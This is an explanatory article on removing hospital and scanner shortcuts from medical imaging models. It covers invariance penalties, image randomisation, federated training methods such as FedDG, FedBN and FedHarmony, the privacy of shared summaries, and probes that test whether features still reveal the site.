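| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 | 7 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty, which performed about as well as mutual information and took far less time. On the radiographs, rebalancing alone accounted for almost all of the gain in AUC. The penalty helped more on the retinal scans, and it also removed more of the confounder from the features. Whether the penalty is worth adding depends on whether developers expect to reuse the features for another task.

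MMD probably did poorly because the study's formula compares the distribution of one pair of numbers with that of the other, not the features of different groups of patients. The formula would give zero if the two pairs were exact copies, even though the pair meant for the diagnosis would then contain everything about the confounder. Comparing the features of different hospitals, as described earlier, doesn't have this flaw. Müller and Berens instead suggest that the poor results come from MMD's sensitivity to how the features are distributed.

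The methods helped less when the shortcut was weaker. On the digits, no method helped much until the match exceeded 85%. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at about 90%, while on the radiographs several methods helped at 70% to 85%. Few collections of hospital images have a match of 95%, although the early COVID-19 datasets had an even higher one.

### Why the gains are often small

With few hospitals, many irrelevant cues look stable. Suppose a network could use 1,000 such cues, each with a 20% chance of having the same relation to the diagnosis at any other hospital as at the first. About 200 cues would look stable across two training hospitals, but only one or two would across five (1,000 × 0.2⁴ = 1.6). Zhang and colleagues trained on just two collections, and cite theoretical work that predicts IRM will fail unless the training environments cover the range of possible ones.

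Different labelling standards can also make a real sign of disease look unstable across hospitals. IRM then penalises a model for relying on that sign, and V-REx may penalise a model for losses that differ only because one hospital's labels are noisier.

Large networks can also satisfy some of these objectives while still relying on a shortcut. If a network memorises its training images, its loss is close to zero at every hospital, and so are the slopes, the variance and the worst loss, whatever cues the network uses for new patients. Developers can check for this by calculating the penalty on held-out patients from the training hospitals, and stop training earlier if it is much higher for them than for the training patients.

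Some published gains come from choosing settings on the test data. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on coloured digits, a popular test for IRM, in which most of the improvement disappeared once researchers stopped doing this. Choosing settings without the test data can take many training runs. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, needed 7,560 runs to compare 30 algorithms on three tasks, or 84 per algorithm and task.

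The penalties can also remove useful information. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, warn that suppressing differences between cohorts can remove signs of disease when prevalence and case mix change. In their example, a study's Alzheimer's patients are older than its healthy volunteers. A doctor needs the patient's age to interpret the size of a brain region, so a model should keep age and discard only the link between age and diagnosis that recruitment created.

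### When a shortcut varies between hospitals

IRM and V-REx are best suited to cases where a cue is strongly related to the diagnosis at some training hospitals and weakly at others, while the real signs of disease stay the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, states explicitly that IRM requires this variation and builds its training sets to provide it.

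Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting in-hospital death from intensive care records. They added a false cue that copied the outcome but was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and 90% in the test region. The AUC of pooled training fell from about 0.87 without the cue to 0.305 with it, and the best of the other methods reached 0.400.

When the researchers chose settings on another region, where the cue was useless, pooled training rose to 0.678 and IRM reached 0.733. Using such a region therefore helped much more than the choice of method did.

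A related experiment distorted the patients' recorded weight by an amount related to the outcome. A larger difference between the training regions raised the AUC for both methods, from 0.388 to 0.556 for pooled training and from 0.418 to 0.655 for RVP. RVP's advantage therefore grew from 0.030 to 0.099.

A similar test on radiographs was less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest. They removed images so that pneumonia was ten times as common in men as in women in MIMIC-CXR, about three times as common in CheXpert, and equally common in both sexes in PadChest. When settings were chosen on the training collections, pooled training had an AUC of 0.640 on PadChest and the best alternative, CORAL, had 0.653. When settings were chosen on NIH images, pooled training had 0.624 and the best alternative, V-REx, had 0.682. No method was consistently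 better. The test was weak, however, because these methods need variety across training collections and there were only two.

These penalties are worth trying when there are many training hospitals, prevalence is balanced, labels are consistent and a known cue varies between sites. Pooled training with balanced sampling should be the comparison, because it takes little effort and sometimes does as well.

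### Randomising how images look

*Appearance randomisation* needs no hospital labels. It randomly changes the brightness, contrast, noise or colours of each training image but keeps the diagnosis. If a scanner's dark images usually come from ill patients, the network also trains on bright images of those patients and dark images of healthy ones, so darkness becomes a less reliable cue.

*Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) treats every image as its own domain and generates random styles for training, so its method is useful when metadata are missing.

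In pathology, *stain augmentation* randomly varies the dye colours. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared it with many other methods on MIDOG22, a collection of tumour images, holding out each of five domains in turn. Ordinary pooled training had an F1 score of 74.7%, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Adding stain augmentation raised this score considerably. The paper concludes that careful pooled training can be good enough when the labelled data are varied.

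*Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) randomly changes statistics of the network's features instead of randomising the pixels. On one outside cohort, this method beat MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the measure.

*Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) passes scans through filters with random weights to change how tissues look, which can imitate a new scanner. In one comparison, the Dice score for its organ outlines came within 1.5 percentage points of the score for a network trained on the target hospital's own scans. But at one prostate imaging site the gap was 12 points. That site used different scanning equipment, and the researchers also mention differences in patients' health, which random filters can't imitate.

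Randomisation also leaves some shortcuts in place. Changing the contrast doesn't alter the position of a patient's shoulders or the shape of a metal marker, so a network can still use either. Changes that are too strong can also hide real signs of disease, such as a faint haze in the lung or the darker stain of a tumour.

A method that works on one task may not work on another. Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta tested leading single-source training methods in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* (2026) and found that these methods failed to transfer between collections of diabetic eye disease images. Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments don't show which approach is better for radiographs, because they used random flips, rotations and crops but didn't vary brightness or contrast.

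## Training across hospitals without pooling the images

The training methods described so far need one computer that can read every hospital's images, and privacy laws often prevent hospitals from sending them. In *federated learning*, each hospital, called a *client*, keeps its images, trains a copy of a shared model, and sends back the copy's weights.

### Federated averaging

The most popular procedure is federated averaging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, describe it as a round of four steps that repeats until the model stops improving:

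1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images for a set number of passes.
3. The hospitals send their new weights to the server.
4. The server averages the weights, giving each hospital a share in proportion to its number of images.

If hospital *k* has *N*ₖ of the *N* images and ends the round with weights *θ*ₖ, the new model is

*θ* = Σₖ (*N*ₖ/*N*) *θ*ₖ.

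Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 300 and 100 images, and one of the model's weights ends the round at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 respectively. The average in proportion to image count is (500 + 60 − 10)/1,400, or 0.39, compared with 0.20 if each hospital counted equally. The largest hospital has most of the influence because it holds 1,000 of the 1,400 images.

Each set of weights reaches the server from an identified hospital, so it comes with an environment label without anyone reading an image header. Like any hospital label, it mixes scanner, case mix and labelling habits. It can also mix in the type of scan. *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) considers clients that each hold a different type.

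Some invariance objectives are easy to adapt to federated training because each hospital can send its loss as a single number. *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation* (2022) presents federated averaging as the counterpart of pooled training and gives federated versions of Group DRO and V-REx. Gradient reversal and CORAL are harder to adapt because they compare features from several hospitals, and no single computer has all those features.

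### Why averaging keeps the shortcut

Averaging models trained separately at each hospital can bring back the shortcut, even though a hospital's signature can't distinguish its ill patients from its healthy ones.

In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each and pneumonia rates of 40% and 10%. Suppose a simple model has only a baseline score and a weight for A's signature, and starts by predicting 25% for everyone. That is too low at A, so a gradient step of size 1 there raises both the baseline and the signature weight by 0.15. The prediction is too high at B, so the same step there lowers the baseline by 0.15, but it doesn't change the signature weight because B's images don't have the signature. Averaging the two hospitals' models returns the baseline to its starting value but leaves the signature weight 0.075 higher, so the shared model now predicts a higher risk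 for A's patients because of where they were scanned.

Federated averaging can learn the same hospital shortcut as pooled training. If every hospital takes one plain gradient step on all its images before each average, the two methods produce the same model. Longer local training makes the models differ, but doesn't reliably remove the shortcut.

Features learned from brain scans also keep much of the site information after federated training. In *FedHarmony*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2022) trained networks to estimate age from scans at four sites, then trained a classifier to identify the site from the features. The classifier was right 86% of the time after pooled training and 64% after federated averaging.

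### Participating hospitals and new hospitals

A federated model may have to serve the hospitals that trained it, or a hospital that took no part. If only the participating hospitals will use it, each can keep its own version of some layers. *Federated domain generalization* is the harder task of training a model that also works at a new hospital. Researchers test it with leave-one-site-out validation, which leaves one hospital, or client, out of the training rounds. *FedFA* (2023) reports that federated methods still do significantly worse on new clients than on participating ones, a difference known as the participation gap.

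Accuracy for participating clients and accuracy for new ones may not conflict much when the task is to outline an organ. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, includes five datasets from outside the federation. One method, FedLWS, was the most accurate for most participating clients on blood vessels and the prostate, and it also did best on new datasets of the same kinds. The paper suggests that improving results for participating clients could help new ones more directly than techniques designed for generalization.

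That advice is riskier for diagnosis. Nearly every image in an outlining task contains the organ, so knowing the hospital reveals little about the answer. A diagnostic model can gain accuracy at participating hospitals by learning their disease rates, but knowing those rates would not help it at a new hospital.

The 2023 survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* divides methods for generalizing to new clients into those that change how each client trains and those that change how the server averages their updates.

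### Exchanging the style of images

Liu and colleagues changed the local training so that each hospital could give its own images the appearance of other hospitals' images. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The *amplitude* of a wave is its strength, and its *phase* determines where its peaks fall. The amplitudes of the broadest waves carry much of the overall brightness and shading, while the phases carry most of the shapes.

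Every hospital uploads the amplitudes of all its images to a bank that the other hospitals can read. During training, a hospital takes one of its own images, draws the amplitudes of an image from another hospital, and mixes the two for the broadest waves only:

new amplitude = (1 − λ) × own amplitude + λ × other hospital's amplitude.

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one wave has an amplitude of 100 in the hospital's own image and 60 in the other, λ = 0.25 gives a mixed amplitude of 90. The hospital then rebuilds the image with its original phases. The anatomy and the label stay the same, but the image looks more like one from the other hospital. With the study's settings, the mixing changes only about 49 of the 147,456 waves in a 384 × 384 image.

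The network first updates its weights on the original image. Training then tests the updated weights on the restyled versions, and corrects the original weights if the updated ones don't work there. An extra loss term keeps features at the edge of the organ distinct from features just outside it, whatever the style.

Liu and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs from four centres and prostate MRI scans from six sources, holding out each centre or source in turn. The table gives average Dice scores, in percent, at the held-out sites.

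| Training | Retina | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 85.01 | 85.57 |
| Federated averaging with a jigsaw task | 86.06 | 86.26 |
| FedDG | 87.03 | 87.39 |

FedDG beat federated averaging at every held-out prostate site, by 1.15 to 2.69 points. The jigsaw method, in which the network also learns to reassemble shuffled pieces of an image, doesn't require hospitals to exchange image information. It achieved about half of FedDG's gain on the retina and more than a third on the prostate. A federation should therefore try such local methods before it agrees to share amplitudes.

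When Liu and colleagues increased the number of training hospitals from one to five, prostate results at held-out sites improved under both federated averaging and FedDG.

These were outlining tasks, and exchanging styles could do more harm in diagnosis. The amplitude of the broadest wave is the image's total brightness, which changes when pneumonia whitens much of a lung. Mixing in amplitudes from healthy patients could make the pneumonia fainter while the image is still labeled "ill".

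The borrowed styles also come only from participating hospitals. In *FedDAG*, Che, Wu and colleagues argue that recombining these styles may not reproduce the differences found outside the federation, so their method generates new styles instead.

### Keeping normalisation layers local

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each feature, such a layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) leaves these layers out of the average, so each hospital keeps its own and shares the rest of the network.

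Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at hospital A, and a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 at hospital B. Local normalisation turns both a value of 12 at A and 24 at B into +1. With the averaged mean of 15 and standard deviation of 3, they would become −1 and +3, and the later layers would receive very different inputs for two equivalent scans.

Li and colleagues tested FedBN on brain activity recordings from four institutions in the ABIDE autism collection. The network had to distinguish autistic people from others. The table gives accuracy on test data from the same four institutions, averaged over five runs.

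| Institution | People | Trained alone | Federated averaging | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 167 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| University of Utah | 52 | 73.4% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| University of Michigan | 88 | 64.3% | 70.7% | 68.6% |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | 63 | 57.3% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

FedBN did better than federated averaging at three institutions and worse at Michigan, with an average gain of 0.9 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from collaboration itself, since federated averaging gained about 4.6 points over each institution training alone.

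A new hospital that joins the training can take the shared layers and learn its own normalisation layers from its images. If it only wants to use the model, Li and colleagues suggest averaging the scales and shifts that the participating hospitals learned, and calculating the means and standard deviations from the new hospital's images. They tried this only on handwritten digits that had been thickened, thinned, swollen or broken. On two sets of these digits, FedBN reached 92.5% and 94.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% and 93.6% for federated averaging.

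For this, the new hospital needs a sample of images from patients like those in the training data, as it would for ComBat, but the images don't need diagnoses.

Federated versions of ComBat also have trouble with new hospitals. *Distributed Harmonization* (Hoang, 2024) presents a version that groups sites whose data have similar patterns, so it can be used at new sites.

### Giving more weight to hospitals the model fits badly

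The server can also change the shares in the average. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, base them on each client's *generalization gap*. This is the loss of the shared model on a client's data minus the loss of the model that the client had trained itself in the previous round. A large gap means that averaging has made the model much worse for that client, so the server raises its share. With *G*ᵢ as client *i*'s gap and *μ* as the average gap,

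new share = old share + *d* × (*G*ᵢ − *μ*)/maxⱼ(*G*ⱼ − *μ*),

where *d* starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. The server then sets any negative share to zero and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

If three hospitals start with equal shares and have gaps of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, the average gap is 0.20. The first hospital's share rises from 0.333 to 0.383, and the other two shares fall to 0.308 each. Each hospital sends only one extra number per round.

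Zhang and colleagues held out each client in turn on three collections of everyday pictures. Average accuracy was 63.10% with shares based on size, 63.79% with equal shares and 65.06% with shares based on the gap. About a third of the improvement therefore came from no longer favouring large clients.

The earlier experiments with gap-based shares used no medical images. *FedSemiDG* (2025) applies these shares to medical image segmentation with few labels, and *FedRD* (2026) uses a similar rule on everyday pictures. In a hospital federation, giving more influence to hospitals with larger gaps could favour the least reliable data. A model trained on a hospital's ten scans can memorise them, which brings its loss close to zero and widens the gap between its loss and the shared model's. Careless labels can also widen the gap.

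### Unlearning the scanner from feature summaries

Adversarial unlearning requires a site classifier trained on features from every site. In *FedHarmony*, Dinsdale and colleagues address this by having each site share the mean and standard deviation of each feature across its people. Another site can then draw random values from the corresponding normal distributions and use them in place of the real features.

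Each site runs the task, site and confusion steps from the pooled version. The site classifier trains on the site's own real features and on simulated features for every other site. A penalty keeps the local weights close to the shared model, and the server counts every site equally when it averages their models.

The experiment used ABIDE scans of 386 people from NYU, Yale, UCLA and Trinity, of whom 84 were in the test set.

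| Training | Average error in age (years) | Site identified |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.70 | 86% |
| Federated averaging | 3.69 | 64% |
| Equal shares, no unlearning | 4.06 | 42% |
| Unlearning only | 8.23 | 95% |
| Unlearning and weight penalty | 3.42 | 35% |
| All three (FedHarmony) | 3.42 | 29% |

FedHarmony reduced the error by 0.27 years and brought site identification near the 25% that Dinsdale and colleagues treat as chance. That figure is appropriate if the sites count equally. If each person counts equally instead, always answering "NYU" would be right 48% of the time, because NYU supplied 40 of the 84 test people. Unlearning failed badly without the other two changes. *FedDAPL* (2025) also penalises weight changes to stabilise adversarial training between clients.

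The test people came from the four training sites, so these results don't show how well the model would work at a new one. In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Trinity supplied feature summaries but no ages, as a hospital might when it first joins. The error there was 4.69 years, compared with 5.96 for federated training with the weight penalty alone and 7.29 for pooled training without Trinity. The test set included only ten people from Trinity.

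A separate mean and standard deviation for each feature also omit the correlations between features. The simulated features are therefore uncorrelated, unlike the real ones at a site, so a site classifier could learn to tell real from simulated instead of one scanner from another. Much of what unlearning removes might then be a difference that the simulation created.

### Passing one model from centre to centre

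Federated averaging works poorly when hospitals have only a few scans each, because each hospital's copy of the model can overfit before the server averages the copies. A *travelling model* is a single copy that each hospital trains on its own scans and then passes to the next. Once every hospital has trained it, another cycle starts in a different order.

Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024) added unlearning to this procedure in *HarmonyTM*. They used 1,817 brain scans of people with and without Parkinson's disease, from 83 centres with 23 types of scanner. They first trained the network to recognise the disease, then froze its features and trained a second classifier to recognise the scanner type. The model then cycled through the centres 30 times. Each centre ran the task, site and confusion steps on every batch of at most five scans, then passed the model on. The centres didn't have to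 share features, because the scanner classifier travelled with the model.

| Training | Disease accuracy, before and after | Disease AUC, before and after | Scanner identified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 75%, 74% | 0.79, 0.81 | 65%, 30% |
| Travelling model | 72%, 76% | 0.78, 0.82 | 54%, 30% |

Unlearning didn't make diagnosis less accurate, and the travelling model's accuracy improved slightly. The share of patients it detected rose from 67% to 83%, but the share of healthy people it correctly cleared fell from 75% to 69%.

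The scanner result is harder to interpret. After unlearning, the classifier assigned most scans to the Siemens Skyra or the Siemens Trio Tim, which together produced 37.5% of the test scans. Naming a common scanner without looking at the images would give close to 30% accuracy. The features may have lost the scanner information, or the classifier may have stopped using it. Travelling could encourage the second outcome, because when every scan in a batch comes from the same scanner, the classifier can reduce its loss by naming that scanner regardless of the features.

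Souza and colleagues did not report results on centres left out of training.

### One diagnosis, several scanners or very few patients

Centres in a federation can have very different mixes of patients and healthy people. In the HarmonyTM data, 44 of the 83 centres scanned only healthy people and nine scanned only patients, by a count of the centres that Souza and colleagues list. These 53 centres hold only about a quarter of the scans. At a centre with only healthy people, a model can lower its loss by predicting "healthy" for everyone, and training at the other centres then has to correct this.

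Labelling scans by scanner type can restore some of the overlap. Several of the healthy-only centres used the GE Discovery 750, as did a centre in Calgary with 79 patients and 42 healthy people. Grouping their scans allows a comparison between patients and healthy people that the healthy-only centres couldn't make alone, as long as machines of the same model produce similar images. Healthy-only centres could also skip the task step and contribute only to unlearning on healthy people, an option described earlier for pooled data. Souza and colleagues instead used everyone's scans in every step.

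When a hospital with several scanners acts as one client, its single label hides the differences between scanners. One centre in the data scanned 27 patients and 13 healthy people on four types of scanner. A hospital like that can use the scan headers to label each scan by scanner, or it can act as several clients. But splitting it into four clients leaves fewer people in each, so the summaries are noisier and reveal more about each person.

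More than half of the centres (43) had fewer than ten scans, and 21 had fewer than five. Weighting centres by size would give a centre with two scans about 0.1% of the average. Weighting them equally would give it 1.2%, the same as the UK Biobank centre with 245 scans, so each person at the small centre would count about 120 times as much as each person at the UK Biobank centre. A compromise is to cap the weight of large centres and merge small ones that use the same scanner type.

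Someone should first check how diagnoses are divided among sites, but nobody in a federation can see all the records. Each hospital can instead count its own ill and healthy patients for each scanner type. If the counts are sensitive, the hospitals can hide them and still obtain the totals. Suppose hospital A has 12 ill patients on one scanner type, hospital B has 7, and the two agree on the secret number 50. A reports 12 + 50 = 62, B reports 7 − 50 = −43, and the server adds these to get 19. The totals show whether each scanner type was used for both ill and healthy patients, but not whether each hospital used it for both.

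Counting also requires the hospitals to use the same names for scanners and the same standard for a diagnosis. Radiologists at every hospital could label the same set of public images to check whether they apply the same standard.

### Testing without pooling

Each hospital can calculate its own AUC and send it to the server, but comparing these AUCs with the pooled AUC requires scores from every hospital. Each hospital could send two histograms of its scores, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients, and the server could estimate the pooled AUC from them.

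Several recent studies test models on sites excluded from training. *FedStain* (2026), which models differences in staining, leaves out each of the five hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of 455,954 lymph node images, in turn. *FedDAPL* trains on 1,587 MRI images from 15 sites and tests on 19 other sites. One training site supplies about 60% of the images, so weighting sites by size would give it most of the influence.

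An average over held-out sites can hide a complete failure at one of them. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) tested federated training on four sites, with simulated blurring and loss of contrast. The new method had the best average, but every method had a Dice score of about 0.02 to 0.03 at one held-out site, where the simulated damage had made the catheter nearly invisible. Image quality rarely differs that much between real hospitals, but they also differ in patients and labelling, which blurring can't imitate.

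The experiments with FedDG, FedBN, FedHarmony and HarmonyTM simulated a federation using data already collected in one place. Souza and colleagues ran all 83 centres on one computer. Simulation is a fair way to compare training methods, but it doesn't test whether hospitals can keep their labels, headers and software consistent.

### What the shared information discloses

Keeping images at the hospital doesn't by itself make federated training private. Model weights can contain traces of the training images, and most methods for handling differences between sites require hospitals to share information beyond the weights.

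| Method | What leaves the hospital besides ordinary weights |
|---|---|
| FedDG | The amplitudes of every image |
| FedBN | Nothing extra; the normalisation layers stay |
| Gap-based shares | One number per round |
| FedHarmony | A mean and a standard deviation for each feature |
| HarmonyTM | The scanner classifier's weights |

Liu and colleagues say that nobody can reconstruct an image from its amplitudes alone, but they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues consider exchanging amplitudes an added privacy risk, and *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025) points out that FedDG shares statistics of the data directly between clients. In some X-ray imaging, physicists reconstruct objects from amplitudes when they have enough other information, such as where the object ends. The black background of a brain scan might give an attacker similar information.

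FedDG could get the same results while sharing much less data. It uploads all of each image's Fourier amplitudes but mixes only about 49 of them. Because amplitudes come in equal pairs, 25 numbers per greyscale image would be enough.

Dinsdale and colleagues argue that means and standard deviations contain no information about individuals. That is reasonable for NYU, which had up to 127 people in training, but not for very small sites. If a site has two scans with feature values of 3 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so anyone can recover both values as 5 − 2 and 5 + 2. Twelve of the centres in the HarmonyTM data contributed exactly two scans. Souza and colleagues object to FedHarmony more broadly, because they think sharing information to generate features contradicts the purpose of distributed learning.

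A federation can set a minimum number of people for each summary and add random noise to what it shares. *Differential privacy* is a formal way of adding noise that limits how much any one person's data can change the output. Dinsdale and colleagues recommend combining it with their method but didn't measure the effect on accuracy. The noise has to be larger for small hospitals, whose summaries are already the least precise.

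Shared styles and summaries can also identify the hospital, which may partly undo the de-identification of image headers. Someone with a de-identified scan and a bank of each hospital's typical amplitudes could compare the two and make a good guess at which hospital the scan came from.

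## Testing whether features still reveal the site

Harmonisation, adversarial unlearning and dependence penalties all aim to produce features that contain less information about the hospital. To check whether they worked, researchers can train a new probe to predict the site from the finished features. *Residual site decodability* is how well the probe does this.

### How to run the probe

Researchers first freeze the feature extractor so that the test can't change the features. They then need patients whose images weren't used to train it, because unlearning may hide the site in the training images but leave it detectable in new ones. They split these patients into one group for training the probe and another for testing it. Both groups must include patients from every site, since a probe can't identify a hospital that was absent from its training data. Leave-one-site-out validation, which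 suits tests of diagnosis, therefore doesn't work for a site probe.

Detecting both simple and more complicated site signatures takes a linear probe, such as a logistic regression, and a nonlinear one. For the nonlinear probe, Rahbar used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. A nonlinear probe can detect differences that a linear one misses, as in the earlier example of two brain regions whose correlation differed between sites.

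Plain accuracy rewards a probe for always naming the largest site, which made some of the federated results hard to read. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by calculating the share of correct answers at each site and averaging the shares. With *K* sites, guessing gives 1/*K*, so Rahbar rescales the balanced accuracy *b* to

site score = (*b* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*).

A score of 0 means chance-level accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 gives a score of 0.80 with two sites and 0.88 with six. Rahbar also sets negative scores to 0, which slightly raises the average. If the features contain no information about the site and the scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average becomes about 0.02.

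Testing on a single random split of the patients can mislead. Rahbar repeated each main probe on 50 splits, with 70% of people for training and 30% for testing, and found that a single split could move a site score by 0.03 to 0.05. Weaker signals were affected more seriously. In 30 comparisons of pretrained and untrained networks on age, sex and diagnosis, the pretrained network led by at least 0.05 in five on a single split, but in only one when averaged over all 50. The largest single-split lead, 0.241 against 0.084, shrank to 0.023. Repeating the split doesn't add new people, though, so the spread of the results still understates how much they would vary with other patients.

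### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Developers who use adversarial unlearning already have a site classifier, and they may want to report its accuracy at the end of training. That accuracy only measures how well this particular classifier can identify the site from the extractor's features. Suppose the extractor produces two features, and the classifier has learned to use only the first. If training moves the scanner's signature into the second feature, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, but a new classifier that uses both features could still identify the site every time.

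The old classifier might find the second feature with more training, but developers often stop training when its accuracy reaches chance. The classifier may also be too small to use the site information in the features, or it may have learned to predict a common scanner or to reverse its answers, as in the unlearning experiments described earlier.

A new probe is trained from scratch on frozen features. In Bouaziz and Chebouba's experiment, such a probe still identified which collection an image came from 85% of the time.

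### When chance is the wrong target

A probe at chance would mean that the features are independent of site, and that is too much to ask when disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose researchers take equal numbers of images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% show pneumonia, and NIH, where 1.2% do. A perfect diagnostic model outputs the true diagnosis and nothing else. Anyone who answers "Mount Sinai" for every image with pneumonia and "NIH" for the others will be right for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 98.8% of the NIH images. The balanced accuracy is

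(0.342 + 0.988)/2 = 0.665.

For any two sites with prevalences *p*₁ and *p*₂, the diagnosis alone identifies the site with a balanced accuracy of ½ + |*p*₁ − *p*₂|/2. If no possible probe can beat 0.5 in this dataset, the features can't contain the full diagnosis. Even the predictions of a model that detects 80% of pneumonia cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients would identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of about 0.62.

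Researchers can fix this by probing for site among patients with the same diagnosis. They train and test one probe on patients with pneumonia and another on patients without it. The diagnosis is constant within each group, so the probe can't use it to predict the site, and a score of 0.5 becomes a sensible target again. This tests whether the features are independent of site given the diagnosis, a condition that a perfect diagnostic model can meet. Both scores matter because a scanner may affect images of diseased lungs differently from images of healthy ones.

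The group with the disease is often small. With 20 test patients from each hospital, a probe that guesses at random will have a balanced accuracy between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of tests. Researchers can instead keep all the patients together and estimate the score they would expect if the features revealed only the diagnosis. To do this, they shuffle the hospital names among the patients with pneumonia, separately shuffle them among the patients without it, and train the probe again. Each hospital keeps its pneumonia rate, but every other link between features and hospital disappears. A perfect diagnostic feature would score 0.665 with the real names and about the same with the shuffled ones. A clearly higher score with the real names means the features reveal something about the hospital besides the diagnosis.

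The features may reveal the site through something other than the scanner, since the two hospitals also differed in labelling and in how sick their patients were. Matching patients on age, sex and severity narrows the possible explanations, as it does in matched test sets.

Repeated scans of the same tissue allow an even cleaner test. *PLISM* is a public pathology dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring slices of 46 tissue types with 13 protocols and scanned each slide on seven machines. Every tissue type appears with every combination of stain and scanner, so tissue type doesn't help predict the scanner, and the right target for predicting the scanner from features is chance accuracy. Such a dataset can test for the effects of scanners and stains, but not for differences between hospitals' patients.

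### Two controls for a brain scan model

Rahbar's single-author preprint from August 2026 used two controls to test whether a high site score means that pretraining taught the model to recognise hospitals. One repeated the probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to check whether pretraining contributed to the score. The other applied the probe to the raw image, to check whether a network was needed.

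Rahbar tested three networks of the same design. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights. The test scans came from 546 people at six ABIDE sites and from a second cohort at six other sites. The table gives site scores for the networks' last stage.

| Input to the probe | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
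| Network pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values | 0.95 | – |

The figure for the shrunken image comes from a single split of the data, so small differences between it and the other rows are not meaningful. The untrained network matched or beat both pretrained ones, and untrained networks of two other designs also scored above 0.9. For these models, the site signal came from the scans, and pretraining neither created nor increased it. Cleaner pretraining data alone would therefore probably not remove the signal. Developers would have to change the images, the features or the training objective.

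The site score also depended on which layer Rahbar probed. In the network pretrained on brain MRI, it rose from 0.71 at the first of five stages to 0.95 at the last. Age was easiest to predict from the middle stage, where probes explained 36% to 43% of its variation across the three networks, compared with 2% to 13% at the last stage. Developers most often reuse the deepest layer, which in this cohort revealed the most about the site and little about age. In the second cohort, however, the site score levelled off or fell slightly after the middle stage, so researchers should probe the layer they intend to use.

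The pattern was different for functional MRI. Site was again the easiest attribute to predict from the raw connection strengths, with a score of 0.81, but passing these through five random layers reduced the site score to 0.36 and removed almost all the information about age. Both controls are useful because an untrained network can lose much of a signal that is easy to detect in the raw data.

The two pretrained networks have the same design, so the result may not hold for other brain models. All the networks predicted diagnosis poorly, and Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison might have missed a benefit of pretraining for that task.

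### Removing site directions from frozen features

Rahbar then tried to remove the site from the frozen features with *iterative null-space projection*, a method from language research. It works in these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the site from the features.
2. Subtract from every patient's features the part that lies along the directions the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat.

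With two sites, the classifier has one weight vector, *w*, and the subtraction turns a patient's features *x* into

*x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*)/(*w* · *w*)] *w*.

If *w* = (3, 4) and *x* = (2, 1), then *w* · *x* is 10 and *w* · *w* is 25, so *x*′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, as it will be for every other patient. The removal has to be repeated because another direction may also separate the sites. With six sites, each round can remove up to five directions. Rahbar tried up to 12 rounds, which could remove up to 60 of the 768 directions at the last stage.

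The subtraction also weakens any sign of disease that points partly along *w*. Suppose a disease raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, a difference of (1, 0) between patients and healthy people. The projection changes this difference to (0.64, −0.48), reducing its length from 1 to 0.8. If the difference lay exactly along *w*, the projection would remove it completely. When disease rates differ between sites, the site classifier will also tend to use signs of disease, so it is safer to find the directions among people with the same diagnosis.

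At the last stage, the projection lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0. Rahbar then tested predictions on sites left out of training. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without removal, 0.626 with projection and 0.616 with ComBat. For autism, which was related to site, ComBat did better than projection because it preserved information about the diagnosis. If it used the diagnoses of test patients, part of its advantage could come from the leak described earlier. Neither method produced a significant gain on held-out sites. Removing site information did not harm performance on these tasks, but the features were averaged over the whole scan and contained little clinical information to begin with.

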